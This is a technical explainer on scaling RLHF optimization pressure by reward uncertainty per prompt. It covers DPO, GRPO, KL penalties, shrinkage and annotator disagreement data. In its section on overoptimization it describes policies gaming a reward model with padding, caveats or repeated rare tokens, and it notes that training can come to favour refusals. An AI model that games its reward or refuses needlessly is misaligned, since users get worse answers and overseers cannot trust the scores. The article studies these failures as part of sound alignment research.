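# Scaling optimization pressure to reward uncertainty on each prompt

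## Preference training, reward error and the kinds of hard prompt

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is a family of methods for training language models on people's judgments of their answers. It suits goals that nobody can write down as a rule, such as a friendly tone or a sensible level of detail. People compare answers, a second model learns to predict the comparisons, and training then shifts the language model toward answers that the second model scores highly. These scores are estimates, and they are more accurate on some prompts than on others. Standard training mostly ignores this, so a one-point difference in score moves the language model just as far on a question unlike any in the second model's training data as on one where hundreds of people agreed. Several research groups have therefore proposed shifting the language model less where the score is uncertain. Judging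 their proposals requires some vocabulary, a little algebra, and a clear understanding of what "difficult" means.

### From comparisons to a reward

*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2026) describes the usual recipe. Developers start with a language model that can already follow instructions. Annotators see a prompt x and two responses, and mark the better one. Developers train a reward model on these comparisons. It is usually a language model with a small extra layer, and it outputs a single number for a prompt and response. A reinforcement-learning algorithm then adjusts the original language model, now called the policy, to raise that number. A frozen copy of the starting model, called the reference policy, is used to limit how far the policy moves from where it started.

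Comparisons yield winners, while the reward model has to produce scores. The Bradley-Terry model, a formula from 1952 for paired contests, connects the two. If the responses y₁ and y₂ have rewards r₁ and r₂, then

P(y₁ preferred) = σ(r₁ − r₂), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)).

Two responses with equal rewards each have a 50% chance of being preferred. The higher-scored response has a 73% chance if the gap is one point and an 88% chance if it is two. Adding a constant to both rewards doesn't change these probabilities, so a score is only meaningful relative to the scores of other responses to the same prompt. Training minimizes −log σ(r(x, y⁺) − r(x, y⁻)), where y⁺ is the response the annotator chose and y⁻ the one they rejected. The loss is 0.13 when the reward model scores the chosen response two points above the rejected one, and 2.13 when it scores it two points below.

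The formula also has an implicit noise level of one. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, make it explicit by dividing the reward difference by a positive scale, here called q, so the probability becomes σ((r₁ − r₂)/q). The larger q is, the less the labels depend on real differences in quality. Suppose the true reward gap is two points on each of two prompts, with q = 1 on the first and q = 4 on the second. Annotators will pick the better response 88% of the time on the first prompt and 62% on the second. A reward model that assumes q = 1 everywhere can match the 62% only by shrinking the gap to half a point. The standard model therefore accounts for noise only by representing a large difference under noisy labels as a small one.

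*RewardUQ* (2026), a framework for comparing reward models that estimate their own uncertainty, makes the same assumption explicit. Standard Bradley-Terry treats the underlying reward as exact and attributes all the randomness to the label. Some researchers instead let the reward itself vary, with a variance that depends on the input (heteroscedastic noise). As that variance grows, the predicted preference moves toward 50%, whatever the gap in average reward.

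### One coefficient for every prompt

Once the reward model exists, training looks for the policy π that maximizes

average of r(x, y) − β · KL(π ‖ π₀).

Here π₀ is the reference policy, and KL, the Kullback-Leibler divergence, measures how differently two policies spread their probability over responses. It is zero when they match. The KL coefficient β sets how strongly the policy is penalized for moving away from π₀. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, explain that the penalty keeps the policy near the text on which the reward model is accurate and stops it from collapsing onto a few high-scoring answers. Lambert reports that most RLHF implementations still included the penalty in 2026. Some training on mathematics omits it; *Reasoning Curriculum* (2025) did so to encourage exploration.

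The objective has an exact solution:

π*(y|x) = π₀(y|x) · exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x),

where Z(x) makes the probabilities sum to one. To see why, divide the objective by −β and move the reward inside the logarithm of the KL term. What remains is the divergence between π and the right-hand side above, plus a term that π cannot affect. A divergence reaches its minimum of zero only when the two distributions are equal.

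Training multiplies the odds of one response over another by exp((r₁ − r₂)/β). With β = 0.5, a one-point reward gap multiplies the odds by about 7. With β = 0.1, it multiplies them by about 22,000. The exponent is a convenient measure of optimization pressure, meaning how far reward differences on a prompt can move the policy from its starting point. Because every prompt has the same β, a one-point gap has the same effect whether it reflects a real difference or pure error.

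The policy still moves furthest on prompts where the score gaps are largest, and some of those gaps are large because the scores are wrong. Aouad and colleagues state the constraint in another common form, as a budget K on the divergence. This budget is an average over prompts, so training can still use most of it on the prompts with the largest apparent gains.

Direct preference optimization (DPO), which Rafailov and colleagues introduced, pursues the same objective without a separate reward model. They solved the equation for the optimum in the other direction, which gives r(x, y) = β log(π*(y|x)/π₀(y|x)) + β log Z(x). In a difference between two responses to one prompt, the awkward Z(x) cancels. Putting the result into the Bradley-Terry formula leaves a loss that involves only the policy and the reference policy:

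−log σ( β log[π(y⁺|x)/π₀(y⁺|x)] − β log[π(y⁻|x)/π₀(y⁻|x)] ).

DPO gives a pair of responses a large weight when the policy currently ranks them against the label, and a small weight when it already agrees with the label. The weight depends on how surprising the label is to the policy, not on how reliable the label is. If an annotator mislabels a pair that the policy ranks correctly, the wrong label gets a large weight.

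Group relative policy optimization (GRPO), from *DeepSeekMath* (2024), scores a batch of sampled responses to one prompt and compares them with each other. Each response receives an advantage,

A = (r − mean of the group) / (standard deviation of the group),

which multiplies the update for every token in it. The DeepSeekMath run used 64 responses per question and a KL coefficient of 0.04 throughout. With rewards of 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, a group that is half right gives advantages of +1 and −1. If only 8 of the 64 are right, each success gets +2.65 and each failure −0.38.

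Dividing by the standard deviation also removes the scale of the rewards. Three responses with scores of 2.00, 2.01 and 2.02 receive the same advantages as three with scores of 2, 5 and 8. If the reward model's error is larger than a hundredth of a point, the differences within the first group are mostly noise, but they still produce full-size updates.

### When the score rises and the answers do not

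Overoptimization occurs when training keeps raising the learned reward while true quality stalls or falls. For example, if annotators comparing explanations of a mortgage tend to choose the fuller one, the reward model learns to treat length as a sign of quality. The policy first adds details that readers want, then adds caveats and repetition that raise the score but make the explanation worse. Lambert lists wordy, confident-sounding answers among the typical cases, along with odder ones in which a policy repeats rare tokens that happen to raise the score. Overfitting is a different problem, in which a model does well on its training examples and badly on new ones. An overoptimized policy can earn high scores even on new prompts, but those scores don't reliably reflect quality.

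In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) made the first careful measurements of overoptimization. They used a large "gold" reward model in place of human judgment and trained smaller "proxy" reward models on its labels. As the policy optimized the proxy reward, the gold reward rose and then declined. Aouad and colleagues reserve the term "overoptimization" for the decline, where true reward falls as proxy reward rises. But a plateau has the same cause, and during it the policy is already moving further from its starting point without gaining true reward.

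Gao and colleagues also work through a toy case in which the proxy equals the gold reward plus independent noise. If the gold reward and the noise are normally distributed, the share of an apparent gain that is real equals the variance of the gold reward divided by the sum of the two variances, so half of the gain is real when the variances are equal. The toy case doesn't fully explain their experiments, where the gold reward sometimes fell as the proxy rose, because that never happens in the toy case. It does show how reward error wastes optimization pressure, and there is no reason to expect the real share of the gain to be the same on every prompt.

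### Two sources of doubt

Machine-learning researchers usually divide uncertainty into aleatoric and epistemic. *Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (Hüllermeier and Waegeman, 2019) surveys this distinction. *JUCAL* (2026), a paper on calibrating classifiers, describes aleatoric uncertainty as what would remain for someone who knew the true distribution of labels, and epistemic uncertainty as ignorance of that distribution. Epistemic uncertainty normally shrinks as data accumulates.

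A forecast of 50% can result from either aleatoric or epistemic uncertainty. Suppose two equally plausible reward models each predict how often annotators will choose y₁. If both predict 50%, the label is a coin flip and there is nothing left to learn, so its variance of 0.25 is entirely aleatoric. If one predicts 90% and the other 10%, their average is still 50% and the total variance is still 0.25, but 0.16 of that is epistemic by the decomposition in *RewardUQ*, because more labels would show which reward model was right.

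Given enough labels, a reward model trained on pooled preferences can distinguish unanimous annotators from evenly split ones, because unanimity produces a large gap between the two answers' scores and an even split produces a gap near zero. *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences* (2026) argues that such a model cannot make this distinction, which slightly overstates the problem. However, a single score cannot distinguish an even split between people with strong views from shared indifference between two equally good answers.

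The distinction between the two kinds also depends on the definitions used. *Position* (2025), a paper on uncertainty in language-model agents, points out that error from an ill-suited model class counts as aleatoric under some definitions and not others. For preference data, the practical test is whether more labels, or different ones, would change the reward model's output.

### Four meanings of "difficult"

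Papers on training describe prompts as difficult for at least four reasons. Each prompt below is difficult for only one of them, assuming that the policy is capable but has no code interpreter and that the reward model was trained mostly on English conversation.

| Kind | Prompt | Do annotators agree? | Is the request complete? | Has the reward model seen similar cases? | Does the policy often succeed? |
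|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contested prompt | "Write a toast for my brother's second wedding that teases him about the first." | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Underspecified prompt | "What time does the game start tomorrow?" | Yes, if one response asks which game | No | Yes | Yes |
| Unfamiliar prompt | "Put this ferry notice into Faroese: no sailings today." | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| Hard task | "What is the 300th prime number whose digits are all odd?" | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |

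On a contested prompt, competent annotators disagree about which response is better. One reader finds a toast charming and another finds it cruel, and no missing fact would settle the disagreement. In a milder case, one user likes a detailed answer and another finds it too long. More labels would measure the split more precisely but would not remove it. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025), a large effort to curate preference data, concluded that some preferences stay ill-defined or non-universal even under a structured protocol.

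An underspecified prompt leaves out something the answer depends on. *Beyond Consensus* (2026), a survey of annotator disagreement, notes that such tasks allow several valid readings and so lead annotators to diverge systematically. This can look like disagreement over a contested prompt, but it disappears once the missing detail is supplied, such as the name of the game the prompt asks about. *JUCAL* makes the general point that an extra input can remove uncertainty that had looked irreducible. Whether annotators disagree also depends on the responses they see. They may split over two responses that guess different games, but may not if one response guesses and the other asks a clarifying question.

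An unfamiliar prompt is unlike the reward model's training data. The policy may have learned decent Faroese in pretraining, and any Faroese speaker could judge the result, but the reward model is extrapolating. Its uncertainty is epistemic, and reducing it takes the right kind of data. *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind* (2026) describes cases where one example from a new source helps when no amount of data from the usual source would. Another million English comparisons, for example, might barely improve the reward model's accuracy on ferry notices in Faroese.

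In a simplified setting, Aouad and colleagues prove that the true gain from training is at most the spread of true rewards times √(2 · min{K, log(1 + 2pM)}), where K is the optimization budget, M is the number of comparisons and p is the share of all possible responses that are relevant to a prompt. Once K exceeds the logarithm, increasing it further does not raise the bound. The theorem assumes a single p and a single K, so it does not cover prompts that differ in these values. Still, a prompt with few relevant comparisons would seem to justify little optimization.

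On a hard task, the policy rarely produces a good response, but the reward can still be perfectly trustworthy, since a few lines of code will find the 300th such prime. If the policy answers correctly 1% of the time, a GRPO group of 64 has about a 53% chance of containing no correct answer to compare with the wrong ones. For this reason, *Reasoning Curriculum* kept only groups with at least one right and one wrong answer. Hardness depends on the policy as much as on the prompt, and the question becomes easy for the same model when it has a code interpreter.

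Some measures of difficulty don't distinguish between these kinds of hard prompt. *Difficulty-Based Preference Data Selection by DPO Implicit Reward Gap* (2025) measures the difficulty of each preference pair by the gap between the two rewards implied by a DPO-trained policy. A gap near zero could mean that annotators disagree, that the prompt is beyond the model's ability, or that the two responses are nearly the same. Real prompts can also be hard in several ways at once, as when someone asks in Faroese about a drug dose, leaves out the patient's age, and raises a point on which doctors differ.

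A single β applies the same rule to all four prompts in the table. The reward for the prime number is exact, so weaker optimization pressure would mainly make the policy slower to learn something it needs. The score on the ferry notice may be little better than a guess. For the toast, even if the reward model had the average opinion exactly right, it would be unclear how strongly to optimize a policy toward the taste of a narrow majority. Should the pressure differ among such prompts, and what could a training run measure to tell them apart?

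## How reward uncertainty changes the training objective

A team that has measured how uncertain the reward is can include that measurement in the training objective in several ways. It can subtract the same amount from every score on a prompt, divide those scores by a measure of the uncertainty, or penalize individual responses. The subtraction has no effect, while penalizing individual responses can change which response scores highest.

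### Subtracting from a prompt and dividing it

Suppose the team lowers every score on an unfamiliar prompt by an amount c(x), because the reward model is unreliable there. The optimal policy becomes

π₀(y|x) · exp((r(x, y) − c(x))/β) / Z(x).

The factor exp(−c(x)/β) is the same for every response to the prompt, and Z(x) shrinks by the same factor, so the two cancel and the policy doesn't change. Rafailov and colleagues state this as a lemma about rewards that differ only by a function of the prompt. Training can only shift probability among responses to a given prompt, so lowering all their rewards equally doesn't favor any of them. The deduction matters only if some responses are exempt from it. If a refusal keeps a fixed score of zero while every real answer loses two points, training will favor refusals.

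Dividing the reward r(x, y) by q(x) has the same effect as multiplying β by q(x), because the exponent in the optimal policy becomes r(x, y)/(β · q(x)). Suppose the reference policy produces two responses equally often, their rewards differ by 2, and β = 1. Without the division, the trained policy gives the better response 88% of the time. This falls to 73% with q = 2 and 55% with q = 10. The better response always remains more likely, but a very large q leaves the policy almost identical to the reference policy.

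Moving from 88% to 73% cuts the divergence from the reference policy by about two thirds, from 0.33 to 0.11. But if the reward was right, it also lowers the average gain over the reference policy from 0.76 to 0.46.

On a single prompt, dividing the reward by q is equivalent to raising β by the same factor. Across prompts the two differ slightly, because r/q − β · KL equals (1/q) · (r − βq · KL), and the factor 1/q gives the prompt less weight in the average. This weighting would not matter if the policy could reach the optimum on every prompt, but real policies share parameters between prompts. The training algorithm can also undo the division, as GRPO does when it divides by the standard deviation of each group's rewards.

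### Penalizing individual responses

A reward model's score may be more uncertain for one response than for another to the same prompt. In *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*, Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026) replace the single score with a probability distribution p over the rewards a response might deserve. They then ask what single number should represent p in the usual objective.

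Their cautious answer imagines an adversary who picks another distribution Q in order to make the reward look as low as possible, and who pays a cost for departing from p. The effective reward is the lowest total the adversary can reach:

r̃ = min over Q of [ average of r under Q + β · KL(Q ‖ p) ].

The rearrangement that gave the optimal policy solves this too. Let C be the average of exp(−r/β) under p, and let Q*(r) = p(r) · exp(−r/β)/C, which is p tilted toward low rewards. Substituting for p turns the bracket into β · KL(Q ‖ Q*) − β log C. The divergence is zero when Q = Q*, which leaves

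r̃ = −β log E[exp(−r/β)].

If p is a normal distribution with mean μ and variance v, the expectation equals exp(−μ/β + v/(2β²)), and the effective reward is

r̃ = μ − v/(2β).

Accounting for reward uncertainty can reverse the order of two responses. For example, if β = 1 and the responses have mean rewards of 3 and 2 and variances of 3 and 0.5, their effective rewards are 1.5 and 1.75. If the reference policy gives both responses equal probability, using effective rewards instead of mean rewards lowers the first response's probability from 73% to 44%.

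Three rules for combining the scores of several reward models follow from the same formula. As β grows, the penalty keeps the adversary from shifting weight between the scores, and r̃ approaches their average. As β approaches zero, the adversary can put all the weight on the lowest score, and r̃ approaches the minimum. If the scores are normally distributed, r̃ is the average minus a multiple of the variance. Researchers had used all three rules as heuristics before Hahami and colleagues connected them.

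The normal formula can be badly wrong when the scores are lopsided. If eight of ten reward models score a response at 3 and the other two score it at −2, the mean is 2, the variance is 4 and the lowest score is −2.

| β | Exact effective reward | Normal formula |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.78 | 1.80 |
| 1 | −0.42 | 0.00 |
| 0.25 | −1.60 | −6.00 |

In the last row, the normal formula gives a value four points below the lowest of the ten models' scores, which no weighting of those scores could justify. Hahami and colleagues point out this failure but still recommend the normal formula as a default for small ensembles, because estimates of statistics beyond the variance are too noisy to use. Even the variance estimate has a typical error of about 71% with five models.

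The coefficient 1/(2β) comes from using the same β for the adversary's cost and the policy's divergence, which Hahami and colleagues describe as a simplification. With the β of 0.04 from the DeepSeekMath run, the coefficient would be 12.5, and a variance of 0.1 would lower a response's reward by 1.25 points. *Uncertainty-Penalized Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Diverse Reward LoRA Ensembles* (2024) instead uses separate coefficients for the divergence and the uncertainty.

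A variance penalty may not reduce optimization pressure on an unfamiliar prompt. If the reward model's uncertainty is the same for every response to the prompt, the penalty subtracts the same amount from each score and cancels out when responses are compared. The penalty favors responses with less uncertain rewards within a prompt, and it reduces pressure on the prompt as a whole only incidentally. Policy updates depend on the difference between scores, which can be accurate even when both scores are wrong in the same direction, so some methods also estimate the covariance of the errors.

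### Why the penalty could be a bonus

Hahami and colleagues derive a second effective reward from a Bayesian argument, and in this one uncertainty raises the score. The argument treats "this response is optimal" as an event whose probability is exp(r/β), with rewards shifted so that the highest possible one is zero. It then asks which responses are likely, given that the event occurred. Averaging over the unknown reward gives

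r̃ = β log E[exp(r/β)],

or μ + v/(2β) in the normal case. The exponential curves upward, so a chance of a very high reward adds more than an equal chance of a very low one takes away. The two responses above now have effective rewards of 4.5 and 2.25, and the uncertain one gets 90% of the probability.

So the same beliefs about the same responses can support a penalty or a bonus for uncertainty. They can also support neither. The reward r enters the ordinary objective linearly, so averaging that objective over p replaces r with its mean μ. A team that cares about expected reward, and whose p is right, should therefore ignore the variance. Penalizing uncertainty requires a further premise, such as that p is too confident or that a terrible answer does more harm than an excellent one does good.

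Worst-case theory doesn't establish that premise, at least in simple settings. *On the Optimality of Batch Policy Optimization Algorithms* (2021) compares three rules for choosing among options from a fixed set of data: raise each option's estimate in proportion to its uncertainty, lower it in proportion, or leave it unchanged. With suitable settings, all three have a worst-case shortfall within a logarithmic factor of the best possible. The paper concludes that this criterion is too weak to tell the rules apart. Pessimism, the rule that lowers estimates, could therefore still do better on the cases that arise in practice.

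### Shrinking noisy scores

A better argument for damping, which doesn't require pessimism, comes from *The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006). The paper showed that choosing the option with the highest estimated value leads to disappointment on average, even when every estimate is unbiased, because the chosen option tends to be one whose error happened to be positive. *The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It*, an online essay on this result, quotes an example in which every option is worth zero and the errors have a standard deviation of one. The highest estimate is, on average, about 0.85 among three options and about 2 among thirty.

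The remedy Smith and Winkler propose is to combine each estimate with a prior before choosing. Suppose the true rewards of responses to a prompt are normally distributed with mean m and variance S, and the reward model adds independent normal noise with variance N. Given a score r, the expected true reward is

m + w · (r − m), where w = S/(S + N).

The reliability weight w equals 1 when the scores are exact and approaches 0 when they are nearly all noise. The terms in m are the same for every response, so they cancel like any other offset, leaving w · r. When the noise is equally large for all responses to a prompt, shrinkage is therefore equivalent to replacing β with β/w. With β = 0.1, a weight of 0.8 raises the coefficient to 0.125, and a weight of 0.25 raises it to 0.4.

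A commenter on the essay gives the example of ten boxes of gold coins, each labeled with an estimate of its contents. One label, 50, is exact. The other nine are 53, 52, 37, 60, 44, 36, 56, 45 and 54, each off by the difference between two rolls of a twenty-sided die. Each of these nine boxes holds 45 coins, so whoever takes the box marked 60 gets 5 fewer coins than the exactly labeled box holds.

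Shrinkage would have prevented this mistake, even without knowledge of the boxes' contents. The nine labels have a variance of about 71.5, and the dice account for 66.5 of it, so the reliability weight is about 0.07. Shrinking the 60 toward the nine-box average of 48.6 gives 49.4, so the box marked 50 is the better choice.

Shrinkage moves both high and low scores toward the prompt's average. If that average is zero and w = 0.25, a score of 3 becomes 0.75 and a score of −3 becomes −0.75, whereas a pessimistic variance penalty would lower both.

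When all the estimates are equally noisy, shrinkage doesn't change their order, so it wouldn't help someone who simply picked the top-scoring response. *The optimizer's curse* (2026), a post on a statistics blog, stresses that in this case the decision itself may be fine and only the forecast of its value is too optimistic. But preference training weighs reward gaps against divergence, so inflated gaps lead it to allow divergence in the wrong places.

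A small example shows how much scaling the pressure can matter. Suppose scores are normally distributed with variance 1 on each of two prompts, and that all of this variance reflects true reward on the first prompt but only a quarter of it does on the second. With β = 1 on both, training raises the true reward by 1 on the first and by 0.25 on the second, an average of 0.625, at an average divergence of 0.5. If the pressure on each prompt is instead proportional to its reliability weight, with the same average divergence, the average true gain rises to 0.73, about 17% more. Extra pressure on the noisy prompt never lowers true reward in this setting, as in the toy case of Gao and colleagues, but it uses divergence that would raise true reward more on the first prompt.

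The calculation assumes the noise variance is known, but estimating it is the hard part. If the reward model's scores are already good posterior means, perhaps because regularization has pulled them together, shrinking them again overcorrects. Standard checks may not show whether the scores are already good posterior means. *Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions* (2026) finds that accuracy, calibration, and evaluation on held-out data each fail to rule out spurious gains from selection when a model estimates how well a chosen policy will do. A reward model can be right on average over all responses but wrong about the ones that training selects.

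The assumption of normal noise also matters, because it makes w the same at every score. If errors have heavy tails, meaning that very large errors are rare but not negligible, an extreme score is more likely than a moderate one to be a mistake, and no single factor per prompt can correct for that. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (2024) argues that a KL penalty doesn't fix reward errors of this kind. For example, raising a response's probability from one in a million under the reference policy to 1% produces a divergence of only about 0.08. If the reward model overrates that response by 1,000 points, the average proxy reward rises by 10.

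Less optimization pressure is also justified when data is scarce, though perhaps not dramatically less. Under the logarithmic bound of Aouad and colleagues, going from a thousand relevant comparisons to a million only doubles the divergence worth allowing. They trained reward models of up to 4 billion parameters on as many as 300,000 comparisons labeled by a 70-billion-parameter reward model. The predicted curve fit the results closely, but they varied the size of the whole dataset, not the amount of data per prompt.

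### Disagreement around a known average

None of this applies directly to a prompt on which people are known to disagree. Suppose half of all readers rate a teasing wedding toast 4 and half rate it 0, while everyone rates a plain toast 1.5. A team has surveyed thousands of readers, so it knows the averages of 2 and 1.5 almost exactly. The teasing toast's higher average is not the result of a lucky estimation error, so if the policy writes that toast, the average rating will be 2.

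If the penalty formula uses the spread of opinion, the variance of 4 lowers the teasing toast's score to 0 when β = 1, and the plain toast wins instead. That might be the right result, since a hurt guest may matter more than an amused one. But it would then be a judgment about how to weigh people against each other, and it would need to be justified as one. Calling the spread "uncertainty" makes that judgment look like a statistical correction.

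Scaling down the rewards on contested prompts respects disagreement no better. It keeps the policy closer to the reference policy, which comes from pretraining text and earlier fine-tuning. If the reference policy writes teasing toasts 95% of the time, scaling the rewards down strongly preserves that rate, whatever readers think of the toasts.

Disagreement increases estimation error when there are few labels. On an evenly split prompt, the share of annotators choosing one response has a standard error of 25 percentage points with four annotators and 2.5 with four hundred. Some shrinkage is warranted with four annotators, but hardly any with four hundred.

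### Ordinary training already discounts split votes

There is another reason to hesitate before damping contested prompts, which is that standard preference training arguably does it already. Suppose annotators follow the Bradley-Terry model with a noise scale for each prompt, σ((r₁ − r₂)/q(x)). Suppose also that a team wants the pressure to fall as the noise rises, and chooses β(x) = β₀ · q(x). Let Δ be the amount by which training changes the log-odds of y₁ over y₂, starting from the reference policy. The formula for the optimal policy gives r₁ − r₂ = β₀ · q(x) · Δ. Putting this into the preference model gives

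P(y₁ preferred) = σ(β₀ · q(x) · Δ / q(x)) = σ(β₀ · Δ).

The noise scale drops out, leaving the ordinary DPO likelihood with a constant β₀. Adjusting β in proportion to a known q(x) for every prompt would therefore produce the same policy as running standard DPO, without knowing q(x), on enough representative labels. *Disentangling Optimization Scale from Preference Scale in DPO* (Kruzhilov, 2026) makes the general point that DPO's β is the KL coefficient divided by the annotators' noise scale, and that the DPO likelihood cannot separate the two.

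In the earlier pair of prompts, a true gap of 2 gave 88% agreement at q = 1 and 62% at q = 4. With β₀ = 0.1, DPO raises the log-odds by 20 on the first prompt and by 5 on the second. Training a separate reward model and then optimizing against it with a constant β of 0.1 gives the same increases, because the reward model learns gaps of 2 and 0.5.

This makes it easy to damp twice. A team that estimates q = 4 from the annotators' split, and then divides the learned gap of 0.5 by 4, is left with a gap of 0.125. It is also easy to reverse the damping by accident. Dividing Δ by q(x) inside the DPO loss makes the optimal change q(x) times larger, so both prompts would end up with a log-odds increase of 20. (Training that stops early can behave differently, because the coefficient also changes the size of the gradient.)

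The built-in discount is only relative. With an indifferent reference policy, the policy would choose the better response on the contested prompt 62% of the time at β₀ = 1, matching the annotators, but more than 99% of the time at β₀ = 0.1. Someone who thinks a 62–38 split should produce varied answers won't get them from standard training at commonly used values of β.

Whether this counts as a discount depends on whether the 62% reflects a large difference in quality that annotators judge noisily or a small one that they judge well. Khorasani, Mikkola and Grossglauser (2026), in *Uncertainty-Normalized Margins for Direct Preference Optimization*, note that binary labels determine only the ratio of the quality gap to the noise scale, since doubling both leaves every probability unchanged. Ratings of how strongly someone prefers a response can help if they translate into known reward margins.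 Khorasani and colleagues prove that such margins determine the scale only when they can't all be explained by giving each response one number. For example, margins of 1 for A over B, 1 for B over C and 2 for A over C fit the numbers 2, 1 and 0, so they don't determine the scale. If the last margin were 1 instead, they would. However, the theorem assumes that the underlying comparison scores are known, and real annotators supply only labels.

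### Where the discount fails

The cancellation depends on labels that show how people's preferences are split, and an unfamiliar prompt may have no relevant labels. In that case, nothing in the training data keeps the reward model's score gaps small on the Faroese ferry notice. The built-in discount covers disagreement that annotators have expressed but not uncertainty from missing data, so the case for additional damping is much stronger for the ferry notice than for the toast.

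Even prompts seen in training usually have too few labels. Khorasani and colleagues report that most prompts in their training data have only one distinct pair of responses. *Iterative Data Smoothing* (Zhu, Jordan and Jiao, 2024) gives an example in which three responses have true rewards of 1, 0 and 0. Annotators compare the first with the second a thousand times, but with the third only once. That single label has a 27% chance of favoring the third response. Whichever response it favors, the best-fitting reward gap between the two is infinite, because no other label contradicts this one and a larger gap always reduces the loss. So in about a quarter of cases, training on the fitted rewards moves the policy entirely to a bad response, for any finite β.

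Zhu and colleagues also cite the standard result that the fitted rewards converge to the true ones as comparisons accumulate, so the problem comes from pairs the data barely covers. Their method gradually replaces each hard label with the model's predicted probability, so a rarely compared pair has little influence.

Language models don't fit each prompt in isolation, so a thousand different toasts with one label each can teach a reward model that people disagree about teasing, as long as it learns the general pattern instead of memorizing individual labels. That generalization isn't guaranteed. Zhu and colleagues cite earlier findings that a reward model's loss on new comparisons can get worse after a single pass through the data.

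Majority voting also damages the signal by hiding disagreement among annotators. Suppose five annotators judge each pair, each has a 62% chance of choosing the better response, and the dataset keeps only the majority's choice. The better response wins 72% of the time, and the reward gap implied by the labels nearly doubles, from 0.5 to 0.95. With 101 annotators, it would win more than 99% of the time, and a contested prompt would look almost unanimous. *Confidence Calibration under Ambiguous Ground Truth* (2026) describes the same distortion in classifiers: when annotators genuinely disagree, voted labels systematically overstate the probability of the majority class.

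Keeping the annotators' vote shares avoids this. *AI of the People, by the People, for the People* (2026), a paper on applying voting theory to AI, notes that such "soft" labels can preserve valid disagreement and have improved predictions in several settings. A dataset that records a 62–38 split as 0.62 gives DPO or a reward model the probability that the cancellation depends on. This requires several annotators per comparison, and they have to resemble the people whose preferences the policy should serve.

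## What disagreement between annotators measures

A vote share records how many annotators chose each response, but not why they disagreed. A 62–38 split may come from two good answers in different styles, a question with two readings, or a factual error that some annotators missed. Weaker optimization pressure suits some of these causes better than others, so it matters which are common.

### Why votes split

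*Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang et al., 2024) examines two datasets that keep every annotator's judgment. In MultiPref, four annotators compared the responses in each of about 10,000 pairs and marked any preference as slight or significant. In HelpSteer2, which has about 12,000 pairs, three to five annotators scored each response from 1 to 5. The paper counts a pair as divided if annotators preferred different responses and at least one of them had more than a slight preference. By this definition, 39% of MultiPref pairs and 24% of HelpSteer2 pairs are divided.

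The researchers then read samples of divided pairs and sorted the causes of the disagreement into ten categories. They used 100 pairs from each dataset to develop the categories and 50 more to check that three of the researchers applied them consistently. A pair could have several causes, so the columns add up to more than 100%.

| Class | Cause of the split | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|---|
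| Underspecified task | Responses follow different readings of the prompt | 20% | 22% |
| Style | Length and level of detail | 38% | 44% |
| Style | Format | 20% | 32% |
| Style | Aesthetic taste | 14% | 22% |
| Style | Technical complexity | 10% | 10% |
| Refusals | Safety concerns | 16% | 0% |
| Refusals | Claims about what the model can do | 4% | 4% |
| Refusals | One response complies and the other refuses | 5% | 4% |
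| Refusals | Both refuse, in different ways | 20% | 0% |
| Errors | False, broken or degenerate responses | 14% | 24% |

Zhang and colleagues conclude that most of the splits reflect individual preferences rather than annotators' mistakes. Even in the last row, carelessness doesn't explain every split, since two people can notice the same error and disagree about how much it matters.

The most common cause of disagreement is length. When someone asked whether a gold or silver necklace makes a better gift, one response ran to 356 words and the other to 53. Readers can disagree about which length is better while agreeing on everything else. In a human study in *JudgeProfile* (2026), raters agreed on the overall winner in 62% of paired judgments but on individual attributes of the responses in 92%. The study covered only 23 cases, nearly all of them disagreements, but it suggests that people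 often see the same qualities in a response and weigh them differently. If so, a weight that lowers the pressure on a whole prompt would be too coarse, because disagreement about length would also weaken training against a false claim about gold.

### Reward models on divided pairs

Standard training should already discount split votes if the reward model learns the vote shares. Zhang and colleagues tested whether this happens on new pairs. They trained Bradley-Terry reward models from an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, once on majority labels and once on every annotator's label, and measured the probability each reward model gave to the response it preferred.

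| Training labels | Test pairs | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Majority only | High agreement | 79% | 75% |
| Majority only | Divided | 80% | 72% |
| Every annotator | High agreement | 67% | 72% |
| Every annotator | Divided | 66% | 68% |

Keeping every vote made the reward models less confident, but on MultiPref their confidence fell almost equally on contested and uncontested pairs. The discount therefore acted like a larger β for the whole dataset rather than for contested prompts alone, probably because the reward model never learned to predict which new pairs would divide people.

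A small reward gap is therefore a poor sign of a divided pair. Zhang and colleagues measured detection with AUROC, the probability that a random divided pair is ranked as more divided than a random high-agreement pair. Guessing gives 0.5. Their standard reward models scored between 0.44 and 0.49, and two larger public ones scored 0.49 and 0.40. Reward models that predict a spread of scores did better, reaching at most 0.62 on MultiPref and 0.65 on HelpSteer2. Even a score of 0.65 means ranking the two pairs in the wrong order about a third of the time.

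### Training on pairs with more or less agreement

In an earlier experiment, Gooding and Mansoor tested how annotator agreement in a training set affects the reward model and the policy (*The Impact of Preference Agreement in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, 2023). They started with 64,832 human judgments on summaries of Reddit posts. From the comparisons that several people had judged, they built four training sets of 2,000 pairs each: the pairs with the highest agreement, the pairs with the lowest, a mix that matched the spread of agreement in the original data, and a random sample.

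The reward model trained on the mix was the most accurate on held-out comparisons, and the one trained on low-agreement pairs was clearly the worst. Gooding and Mansoor also compared the models' scores with experts' ratings of news summaries. For coherence, the rank correlation was 0.54 for the model trained on the mix, 0.35 for the one trained on high-agreement pairs and −0.13 for the one trained on low-agreement pairs. But for factual consistency, the high-agreement model reached 0.75 and the mixed model 0.35.

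They then used each reward model to train a small summarizer and scored the results with ROUGE, which counts the words a summary shares with a reference summary. The mix produced the best policy before overfitting set in, and low-agreement pairs produced the worst. High-agreement pairs did not improve two of the three ROUGE measures, even though their reward model did well on its own tests.

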